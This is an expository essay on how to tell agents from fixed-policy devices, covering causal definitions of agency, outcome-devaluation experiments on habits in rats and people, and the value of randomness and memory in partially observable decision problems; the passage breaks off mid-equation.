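Suppose a rat can press a lever or rest. Half of its presses produce a food pellet worth 1, resting is worth 0.2, and $\beta = 5$. The rat presses 82% of the time. If the pellet becomes worthless, the rate falls to 27%. If the pellet keeps its value but only one press in ten produces it, the rate falls to 38%. A device with a fixed 82% in its table would press 82% of the time in all three cases.

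The formula uses the agent's own estimates, so changing the world doesn't affect the agent's response until the agent learns of the change. A robot that searches an outdated floor plan also drives to the old charging point.

### The causal definition of agents

Kenton and colleagues use this test to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock that happens to block a pipe, since the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

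The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) is the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is $D \to X \to U$. Going right gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and the advantage of right over left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. The best choice reverses if only one of $p$ and $q$ crosses 1/2, and stays the same if both do.

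| Chance of landing where it chose ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Kenton and colleagues then give every variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism $\tilde{X}$ contains $p$, $\tilde{U}$ contains $q$, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter finds the arrows between mechanisms by varying one mechanism, with everything else held fixed, and checking whether another responds. For this mouse, arrows run from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, because it changes direction when the ice or the cheese changes.

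No arrow runs from the ice to the mechanical mouse's rule, "turn towards the smell". If the ice starts carrying the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse still turns towards the smell and misses the cheese just as often. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gave this mouse the maximum score for goal-directedness on ordinary ground, so changing the ice shows a difference that their measure did not detect.

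Further interventions show what the mouse is after. Suppose an experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, whatever square the mouse is in. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ is different because nothing further along in the graph explains it. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes two checks:

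- it remains when the variable at its source no longer affects anything else;
- it disappears when the variable at its target no longer affects anything else.

A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions, some of them demanding. For example, every agent has to choose optimally after every intervention and break ties in a fixed order, so that it never changes its policy without reason. Different agents also need separate utilities. If a robot assists a human and both have the same utility, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent.

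### Frozen policies and training processes

Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the grid over and over, so it can find out from experience that the ice has changed. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, and the experimenter measures the mouse's decision rule only after its behaviour has settled. A change to an ordinary variable applies to only one trial, after the mouse has settled, so the mouse can't adapt to it. The mouse can therefore adapt to a changed mechanism by slow trial and error, without having to foresee anything.

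A thermostat can't learn from what its actions do. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the frozen policy generally won't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, so the policy by itself isn't an agent. By this definition, the CoinRun network is a device and its training was an agent, because moving the coin during training changed the network's behaviour a good deal, while moving it after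 the network was frozen changed little.

A frozen policy can adapt if its context includes evidence about consequences. Suppose one of two levers pays on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%. A device repeats its last pull if it paid and otherwise switches levers. This rule is a table with four entries, one for each combination of last lever and last result. The device leaves the good lever after 10% of its pulls on it and the bad lever after 90%, so in the long run 90% of its pulls are on the good lever. If someone swaps the payoffs, the device soon makes 90% of its pulls on the other lever, although the table hasn't changed.

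Whether the device has changed its response depends on what counts as context. If the last result is part of the context, the response hasn't changed, because the device does the same thing as before in each context. If we look only at how often it chooses each lever, its behaviour has reversed. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues treat a learner with two or more levers in the second way. They remove the earlier rounds from the graph, so the path from payoff through the last result to the next choice becomes a direct arrow from payoff to policy. On this treatment, the four-entry table seems to qualify as an agent. It also passes the second check for a terminal arrow, because if both levers always pay equally often, it spends half its time on each, whatever the rate. A trained network with a memory could do the same on a larger scale without any change to its weights.

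### Objections to the causal definition

The definition drew several objections when Kenton and colleagues presented it on an online forum. One commenter thought most people take agents to be physical systems, so would find it strange to call a thermostat plus the history of its design an agent. The same commenter saw no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms, and objected to the assumption that a policy stays fixed within a trial. People can change their policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account.

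Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. The definition is clear once somebody has divided the world into variables and mechanisms, but nothing in the physical system seems to determine how to divide it. The commenter thought the paper mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

One of the paper's authors replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, as in the appendix. Human reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in other surroundings, so the author traced them to an "agentic decision by evolution" and compared them with the thermostat, whose agency comes from its designers. The author hoped to separate such cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would probably qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving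 again. This distinction seems necessary because almost everything that evolution or engineers have shaped would have turned out differently under other conditions, so a definition that includes the creation process is very permissive.

The number of experiments is also a problem. The author estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow that way, but for each pair the published algorithm may have to try every joint setting of the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, settings per pair. The author regarded conceptual clarity as the main benefit and thought it enough that someone could run the experiments in principle.

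Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead leaves out whether the reading is correct, the blueprint remains the decision but the thermometer becomes the utility. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. A learner made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value, counts as two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph.

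### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists had been testing animals by intervention long before this. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then made the rats ill with lithium chloride. Some rats became ill after eating the pellets, and over several pairings they came to eat fewer. Other rats had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed it less.

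Pressing the lever produced no pellets during this last test, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction. The rats therefore never got a nasty pellet by pressing, so they couldn't have learned from the lever itself that pressing was now a bad idea. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that devaluation can directly affect pressing only if the animal knows that pressing produces the pellets and can use their present value in deciding whether to press.

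De Wit and colleagues recount later experiments by Adams, Dickinson and others in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food was devalued, while extensively trained rats went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call the first group's pressing goal-directed and the second group's a habit. An observer might not notice any difference during training, since both groups press the lever and eat the food. The usual explanation is that two systems in the brain compete for control and that repetition shifts the balance towards habit. Studies of rats with brain lesions support the idea that the systems are separate.

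### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning provides a formal version of the two systems, which Daw, Niv and Dayan applied to animal behaviour in 2005. A model-based learner computes $Q(c, y)$ from predicted outcomes and their present worth, as in the formula for the agent above. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action in each context and adjusts it after every reward $r$:

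$$Q(c, y) \leftarrow Q(c, y) + \alpha \, [r - Q(c, y)].$$

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes habits in this account as associations between actions and their long-run value. When a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, the stored value summarises how good pressing has been, but doesn't include the fact that pellets were the reason. Making the pellets sickening therefore leaves the value unchanged until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

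Rats still learn during a test without pellets, because every press goes unrewarded. If the stored value of pressing is 0.5, resting is worth 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, then pressing falls below resting after nine unrewarded presses ($0.5 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.19$). A model-free rat will therefore soon stop pressing whether or not it dislikes the pellets. This is why experimenters keep the test short and compare the rats with others that still like the pellets. Model-free rats slow down equally in both groups, while model-based rats that dislike the pellets press less from the start.

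Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't involve values at all. In a model of this type, each context has a strength $H$ for every possible action. Whenever the animal takes action $y$ in context $c$, all the strengths for that context change:

$$H(c, y') \leftarrow H(c, y') + \alpha \, [\mathbf{1}(y' = y) - H(c, y')],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(y' = y)$ is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the others. Reward doesn't appear anywhere. The strengths simply track how often the animal has done each thing in each context, much like the counts with which Orseau and colleagues' observer estimates a device's table.

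| System | Pellets become sickening, no new experience with the lever | The same, with new experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | No change | No change |
| Habit strengths alone | No change | No change caused by the bad result |
| Model-free learner | No change | Presses less after enough bad results |
| Model-based learner | Presses less at once | Presses less at once |

The model-free learner is an agent by the causal definition, which allows a system many trials to adapt. Psychologists would call its pressing a habit because it fails their test, which requires adapting without practice. The two classifications are compatible because they use different criteria.

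### How a habit without values can look like learning from reward

Habit strengths can't find a good action unless something else guides them. Suppose another process determines a share $\rho$ of choices and picks the right action with probability $w$, while the habit determines the rest by reproducing past frequencies. If $f$ is the long-run frequency of the right action, then

$$f = \rho w + (1 - \rho) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = w.$$

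The habit eventually matches its guide, however small the guide's share. With $w = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the right action reaches a frequency of 90%. If the other of the two actions then becomes the right one and the guide is updated, the guide picks the old action only 10% of the time. The overall frequency of the old action drops at once to 50%, then falls gradually to 10% as the habit adjusts. An observer could easily mistake this gradual change for a stored value responding to reward.

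Collins (2025) argues in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that researchers have made this mistake about people. She analysed seven datasets from 594 participants who learned which of three keys was correct for each picture. They had to learn two to six pictures at once, so some blocks overloaded working memory, which is quick but holds little and forgets fast. In most of the datasets, feedback was always accurate.

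Collins focused on mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys, and somebody who learns from bad results should avoid the one they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency seemed to vanish in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size, and in two datasets people's late mistakes were more often ones they had already repeated. Models that combined working memory with model-free learning predicted that people would still clearly avoid past mistakes. The best model instead combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever key the person had pressed, whether or not it was correct. This combination was also the best model in a dataset of 34 people whose feedback was sometimes misleading.

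In Collins's simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself but learned a good policy once working memory contributed to the choices. A model with working memory, model-free values and habit strengths fitted less well, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so Collins doesn't rule out a role for values in other tasks. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption that a few slowly updated quantities both summarise past rewards and drive choices.

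*Hierarchical Action Control* questions the division between value-free habits and goal-directed choice. It proposes that the two cooperate, with one memory for the mechanics of actions and action sequences and another for evaluating them. If this is right, an animal could choose a whole sequence for its result and then carry out the steps by rote. Devaluation tests of the sequence and of a single step might then give different results in the same animal.

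### Failed attempts to induce habits in people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, people should fail the devaluation test after enough training. Tricomi and colleagues tested 31 people and found that those who had pressed keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had done so for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, twice by repeating that experiment.

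| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials | Some coins now cost points |
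| Press a key to win snacks, in New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key to win snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training led to stronger habits. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect ($p = 0.062$), but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. In New York, the three-day group had pressed a key 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group. Both groups slowed down for the snack they had eaten enough of, and a statistical comparison of models moderately favoured the model in which training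 had no effect.

These people knew a pedal press was now pointless because they knew somebody had disconnected a wire, not because they had found out by trial and error. This is good evidence that they weren't relying on a fixed table of signals and pedals. They could still have had such a table, though, because understanding the instructions could have overridden a habit that a less explicit test would have revealed. De Wit and colleagues suspect that their tasks may be insensitive to the length of training.

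De Wit and colleagues also point out that a person may fail the test because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak. They think weak control is the more likely reason that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often respond for devalued outcomes, as earlier researchers had found. "Habit" is therefore to some extent a default label for a failure to adjust, much as a random walker was labelled a "device" because the 2018 test had no other category for it.

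An experimenter can also misjudge how well the devaluation worked. If participants still want the snack a little, pressing for it is reasonable. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Researchers can instead change what the action leads to, as in a contingency degradation test, where responding now prevents a reward that would otherwise arrive. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had no more success with this method in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

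Even in animals, habits can be reversed. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments from his laboratory in which unexpected rewards or a change of context restored goal-directed behaviour. Habits formed when cues in the environment predicted the reward well, but not when the reward was uncertain. So an animal that fails the test in its training box might pass it in a different box.

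### A device that passes

A mechanical rat has two sensors, one for the lever and one for hunger, and a table that maps "lever and hungry" to "press" and "lever and full" to "rest". An experimenter trains it, feeds it pellets until it is full, and puts it back at a lever that produces nothing. The rat doesn't press, so it passes the devaluation test, even though it has no information about what the lever does. Feeding the rat lowered the value of the pellets, but it also changed the context the rat responds to.

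Simple tests can expose this device. The experimenter can rewire the lever to deliver water and deprive the rat of food, and it will still press. Another test uses two levers for two foods and lets the rat eat its fill of only one, as in the snack experiments. But a larger table would pass both tests. With two levers, two foods that are each wanted or unwanted, and three possible results for each lever (either food, or nothing), there are $2^2 \times 3^2 = 36$ combinations. A table with 36 entries and the right sensors would respond correctly to all of them. With six foods, it would need $2^6 \times 7^2 = 3{,}136$ entries.

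The same is true of the model-based learner. Its choice depends on what it observes, what it expects each action to produce and what it currently wants. If all three count as context, its policy is a fixed mapping:

$$\pi(y \mid c, P, u) = \frac{\exp\left[\beta \sum_o P(o \mid c, y) \, u(o)\right]}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left[\beta \sum_o P(o \mid c, y') \, u(o)\right]}.$$

Devaluation changes $u$, an input to the mapping, but not the mapping itself. So whether "the mapping changes" depends on what the experimenter counts as context. If the context includes only the lever and the box, a goal-directed rat's mapping changes and a habitual rat's doesn't. If it also includes everything in the rat's head, neither mapping changes.

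*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* distinguishes habitual from goal-directed action by degree, according to whether the action depends more on its context or its outcome. In the paper's example, Tom has a beer after work. If he drinks it because he wants to get drunk, he would accept another drink with the same effect. If he drinks it out of habit, his drinking depends more on the situation than on the outcome. But a goal can also bring people back to the same situation every day, so an experimenter would have to vary the situation and the outcome separately to tell which matters more.

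The test also works better if the intervention creates a situation that the system can't already have an entry for. The mechanical rat's designer could have included an entry for hunger, and a real rat could have evolved one. A real rat is much less likely to have an entry for "lever present, and sucrose pellets recently made me ill". Without one, its response must come from something more general, such as combining what the lever produces with what that product is worth to the rat.

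In an experiment published in 1992, Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a new food while they were full, then tested them while they were hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. If the rats were following a table of responses, hunger should have affected both groups or neither, depending on whether the table had an entry for hunger. A modeller could still describe the rats as devices by adding "has eaten this food while hungry" to the context, but only after seeing the result.

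## How well can an agent act without memory?

A modeller who adds "has eaten this food while hungry" to a rat's context gives the device a memory. How much an agent loses by having no memory depends on what it can observe. If it can observe the state of its task, it loses nothing, because every finite Markov decision process (MDP) has an optimal memoryless, deterministic policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

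To see why, let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that any policy, with any amount of memory, can expect from state $s$. With $R(s,a)$ for the immediate reward,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \, V^*(s') \right].$$

The right-hand side depends on the state but not on how the agent reached it. Two histories that end in the same state give the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the same action is best after both. Choosing at random between actions can't improve on the best one, because the expected return is only an average of theirs.

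A table can match the behaviour of the best possible planner if the agent can see the whole state. In chess, the arrangement of the pieces isn't quite enough, because the right to castle and draws by repetition depend on earlier moves. A program that also received this information could play perfectly from a table.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, prove the theorem geometrically for the average reward per step. This average is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. In an MDP, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. In a POMDP, the agent has to act the same way in states that look the same to it, so the set of achievable frequencies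 can be curved. The best policy may then be random.

### A corridor with three identical cells

In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent starts in the first of three cells in a row and has to leave at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1. In the first and third cells, "left" and "right" move the agent in the direction named, except that a wall blocks the way left from the first cell. In the middle cell, the two actions are reversed. All three cells look the same to the agent, so a memoryless policy is defined by a single number, the probability $p$ of choosing "right".

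An agent that always chooses "right" goes from the first cell to the second, then back to the first, for ever. One that always chooses "left" never leaves the first cell. For values of $p$ in between, let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the expected total reward from each cell. Then

$$v_1 = -1 + p v_2 + (1-p) v_1, \qquad v_2 = -1 + p v_1 + (1-p) v_3, \qquad v_3 = -1 + (1-p) v_2.$$

The first equation gives $v_1 = v_2 - 1/p$. Substituting this into the second gives $v_2 = v_3 - 2/(1-p)$, and the third then gives $v_3 = -3/p$. Putting these together,

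$$v_1 = -\frac{4}{p} - \frac{2}{1-p} = -\frac{4 - 2p}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is highest when $4/p^2 = 2/(1-p)^2$, so $p = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always "right", or always "left" | No limit to the cost, since the agent never leaves |
| "Right" 5% of the time | −82.1 |
| "Right" 95% of the time | −44.2 |
| "Right" half the time | −12 |
| "Right" with probability 0.59 | −11.7 |
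| Best action in each cell, for an agent that knows its cell | −3 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from randomising at all, since a fair coin is only 0.3 worse than the best probability. But even with the best random policy, an agent takes almost four times as many steps as one that knows its cell.

An agent whose context is just its last action can close the whole gap. It starts with "right" and then alternates, so it chooses "right", "left", "right" and leaves after three steps without finding out where it is.

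The corridor is also difficult for some learning methods. A learner that estimates one value for "left" and one for "right", then takes the action with the higher value, always ends up with a deterministic policy. If it explores on 5% of its steps, it gets −44.2 or −82.1. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, so they can settle near 0.59.

### How much randomness does an agent need?

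Montúfar and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan to show that random memoryless policies can be much better than deterministic ones, and they add some examples of their own. In one, the agent has no information at all. The task has $n$ states and $n$ actions, and each state has one right action. The right action gives a reward of $1$ and takes the agent to a random state, while any other action gives a reward of $-1$ and leaves the state unchanged.

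A deterministic policy gets stuck when it reaches a state that its one action doesn't fit. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly at random, so it needs $n$ tries on average. An agent that remembers its last action can work through the actions in order, which takes $(n+1)/2$ tries on average. With four states, the deterministic policy earns −1 per step in the long run, the random policy −0.5 and the agent with memory −0.2. An agent that could see the state would earn 1.

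Randomising isn't always the right response to uncertainty. In another of their examples, two states look alike, and the best action in each brings a heavy penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both states and leads to a large reward. An agent that could see the state would never take the third action, but one that can't tell the states apart may do well to take it and avoid the risk of the heavy penalty.

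Montúfar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much randomness is necessary. Call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. A deterministic policy has exactly one non-zero probability for each observation. If $u$ observations are ambiguous and there are $A$ actions, some optimal memoryless policy has at most

$$u(A - 1)$$

non-zero probabilities beyond these. In an MDP $u = 0$, so the optimal policy can be deterministic, as before. The limit depends on the agent's sensors and not on the reward. It can't be lowered in general, because some tasks need this much randomness. In the task with no information, for example, the only observation is ambiguous, and the best memoryless policy uses all $n$ actions, $n - 1$ more than a deterministic policy would.

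One test of the idea used a maze with 10 observations and 4 actions. Two cells look the same, and an agent that always makes the same move there gets stuck in a loop and never reaches the reward. It should instead choose at random between east and west. Two observations are ambiguous, so an optimal policy needs at most $10 + 6 = 16$ of the 40 entries in its table to be non-zero.

The experiment compared five families of policies, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 adjustable parameters. The smallest could learn only one distribution of actions for all observations and did very badly. The 11-parameter family did better but was still too limited. The other three could all represent a nearly optimal policy, and the one with 23 parameters learned best. Montúfar and colleagues say this is because it had less to explore and was less sensitive to noise. The experiment used only one maze and five repetitions,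 so it is only modest evidence that the theorem helps in practice.

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, report a sharper limit from later work. At each observation, the agent needs to randomise between at most as many actions as there are states compatible with that observation. An agent that cannot tell two junctions apart therefore never needs to randomise between more than two actions there, even if it has a hundred available.

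Sometimes there is no best amount of randomness. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which an agent has to reach a target, with no time limit. The agent must go up or down in each of three states that look alike. If it always goes up, it reaches the target with probability 2/3. If it goes up with a probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, it is certain to reach the target eventually from two of the states and reaches it from the third with probability $p$, so its overall chance is $2/3 + p/3$. This chance rises as $p$ approaches 1, but at $p = 1$ it drops back to 2/3 because the agent no longer varies its choice. An agent with memory can reach the target for certain.

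Carr and colleagues use randomness in place of human memory. They let people steer an agent through a simulation, record how often they take each action after each observation, and turn these frequencies into a memoryless policy. If a player remembers the way and so goes left at one spot and right at another that looks the same, the resulting policy chooses left or right at random at both. Conversely, when an observer fits a table to behaviour, an entry that looks random may come from a system that remembers something the table omits.

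### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the simplest case in which randomness helps. A driver plans his route home before setting out. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

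If he decides to leave at any exit he sees, he gets 0. If he decides to continue, he gets 1. No fixed rule takes him home. But suppose he continues with probability $q$, making a fresh random choice at each exit. He then expects

$$(1-q) \cdot 0 + q(1-q) \cdot 4 + q^2 \cdot 1 = 4q - 3q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25. Tossing one coin in the bar, to choose between "always leave" and "always continue", would give him only 0.5, the average of the two fixed rules.

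Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision problem absent-minded if one path can lead through two situations that the person can't tell apart. They prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that a random strategy can beat every fixed one only in absent-minded problems. Conversely, every absent-minded problem has some payoffs for which a random strategy beats every fixed one. Ordinary forgetting doesn't make a problem absent-minded. If a driver hears a traffic report, forgets it, and then has to choose a route once, some fixed choice is at least as good as tossing a coin. The corridor with three cells is absent-minded because the agent passes through several look-alike cells on one trip.

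The theorem of McGregor and colleagues, that only a deterministic policy can be uniquely best for some goal, doesn't apply to the absent-minded driver. The proof requires fixing one random choice while leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. The driver can't do this, because fixing his choice at the first exit also fixes it at the second.

In McGregor and colleagues' version of the problem, there are infinitely many identical exits, and the driver succeeds only if he leaves at the second. If he leaves at each exit with probability $q$, he succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$. A fixed rule, whether always leaving or always driving on, never succeeds. The single best memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So if an observer takes limits on memory into account, behaviour that looks random may be the best possible way to pursue a goal.

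However, the attribution fits the driver less well than it fits an agent with unrestricted memory, because his policy doesn't stay optimal from one step to the next. Once he has passed the first exit, he should definitely take the next one, but he still tosses his coin to decide.

The example is best known for a puzzle about planning. Suppose the driver has decided to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so when he finds himself at an exit, it seems natural to assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. If he now calculates the best $q$ from here on, he gets 1/3. But a driver who used $q = 1/3$ at every exit would expect a payoff of 1, the same as if he always continued. If he kept recalculating as his beliefs changed, he would settle on $q = 4/9$ and expect about 1.19. A device that continues with probability 2/3 and never reconsiders would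 do better than either of these drivers.

The calculation wrongly assumes that his decision at one exit also determines what he does at the other. Suppose he instead assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, regardless of what he does at this one. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth $\frac{1}{3} \cdot 4 + \frac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = 2$, and if it is the second, continuing is worth 1. Given his beliefs about which exit he is at, continuing is worth $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 1.6$. Leaving is also worth $0.4 \cdot 4 = 1.6$, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

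Piccione and Rubinstein also find that the optimal plan is consistent if one treats the driver as a collection of separate selves. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry question the original analysis and argue that there is no paradox, although the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) classify the replies that the example attracted.

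### Finding a good memoryless policy

An agent with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is never worse than the best without. Hauskrecht explains that replacing the hidden state with the agent's belief about it turns a POMDP into an MDP, so, as in any MDP, one fixed action for each belief is enough. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes the best policy with memory hard to find.

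A standard method represents the value of each belief as the maximum of several linear functions. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations, looking one step further ahead can turn $n$ functions into as many as $A n^O$. With only two actions and two observations, one function can become 2, then 8, 128, 32,768 and over two billion in five steps. Many of these functions are redundant, but identifying them is intractable in general.

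Memoryless policies avoid this explosion, but finding the best one is still hard. Müller and Montúfar and Carr and colleagues summarise the known results:

| Policies allowed | Difficulty of finding the best one |
|---|---|
| Any, if the agent sees the state | A linear program solves it |
| Unlimited memory, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited memory, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable |
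| Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Memoryless and random | NP-hard, SQRT-SUM-hard, in PSPACE |

Nobody knows a fast method that solves every NP-complete problem, though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and no algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem. SQRT-SUM is the problem of comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. The corridor partly shows why square roots come in, since its best probability is $2 - \sqrt{2}$ even though all the numbers in its description are whole.

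Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite a 1994 paper by Littman showing that memoryless policies are hard to find, and then look for good policies that may not be optimal. Policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs, calculates the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats. This fails when different states produce the same observation, because what the observation indicates about the state depends on the policy.

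In the corridor, for example, an agent that chooses "right" with probability $p$ spends a fraction $1/(4-2p)$ of its time in the middle cell, where the actions are reversed. This is 48% when $p = 0.95$ but only 26% when $p = 0.05$. Changing the policy therefore changes how likely the actions are to be reversed, which affects whether the change is worth making.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes therefore change the policy at only one time step at a time. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, and the policy has a separate table for each step. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely each hidden state is given each observation, and averages each action's value over the hidden states, weighted by these probabilities. It then switches to the best action for each observation. It goes through the steps forwards, then backwards, and repeats. Because it always moves to a neighbouring step, it has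 to recalculate either the state probabilities or the action values for only one step. No change ever makes the policy worse, and the algorithm stops when no change at a single step would improve it. It can therefore get stuck at a policy that could be improved only by changing several steps together.

A small random task with 6 steps has 16,777,216 deterministic policies. The algorithm found the best one after 11 changes, and an exhaustive search confirmed the result. A task with 20 steps, 20 observations and 10 actions has $10^{400}$ deterministic policies, too many to search exhaustively. The algorithm stopped after 45 changes on this task, while a policy gradient method came very close to the same policy after the equivalent of 400 changes. On a task with 200 states, and 50 observations and actions, the algorithm took 0.7 seconds to reach a policy that policy gradient took 516 seconds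 to reach. The largest task, with 500 states and 50 steps, took the algorithm about 15 seconds.

Another version, which learned from data, worked best when the learner could see the hidden state during training, as it could in a simulator. The finished policy still used only observations.

These experiments measure how quickly one can find a memoryless policy, not how much better an agent with memory would have done. Van Zuijlen and Antunes mention that in 2023 Cohen and Parmentier computed memoryless policies for a large set of benchmark POMDPs, and that in 60% of them the policy came within 20% of the optimal value with memory. Forgetting the past thus often seems to reduce performance fairly little, but in the other 40% the shortfall was more than 20%.

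Van Zuijlen and Antunes also doubt that random memoryless policies are generally better than deterministic ones, partly because of Cohen and Parmentier's results. Randomness can't help in their own setting because the policy has a separate table for each time step. The agent never uses the same entry twice in one run, so it is never absent-minded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, and some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Knowing the time step partly substitutes for memory. With a separate rule for each step, the agent in the corridor could choose "right", "left" and "right" and leave after three steps.

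### Memory in the body and the surroundings

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver can't use an external device to keep track of where he is. A real driver might start in the left-hand lane and follow a rule based on his lane. If he reaches an exit in the left lane, he drives past it and moves to the right lane, and if he reaches one in the right lane, he leaves. This rule takes him home and earns 4. He still remembers nothing and acts only on what he sees at the time.

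The lane needn't be perfectly reliable either. Suppose traffic pushes him back into the left lane between the exits with probability $\delta$, and he then misses his exit and gets 1. His expected payoff is $4 - 3\delta$. Even if this happened on half his trips, he would average 2.5, nearly twice as much as with the best random rule.

Müller and Montúfar note that the same trick works for any policy with a finite memory. The modeller adds an external store to the state of the task and lets the agent read from it and write to it. If $m$ is what the store contains now and $m'$ what the agent writes, the policy is

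$$\pi(y, m' \mid x, m),$$

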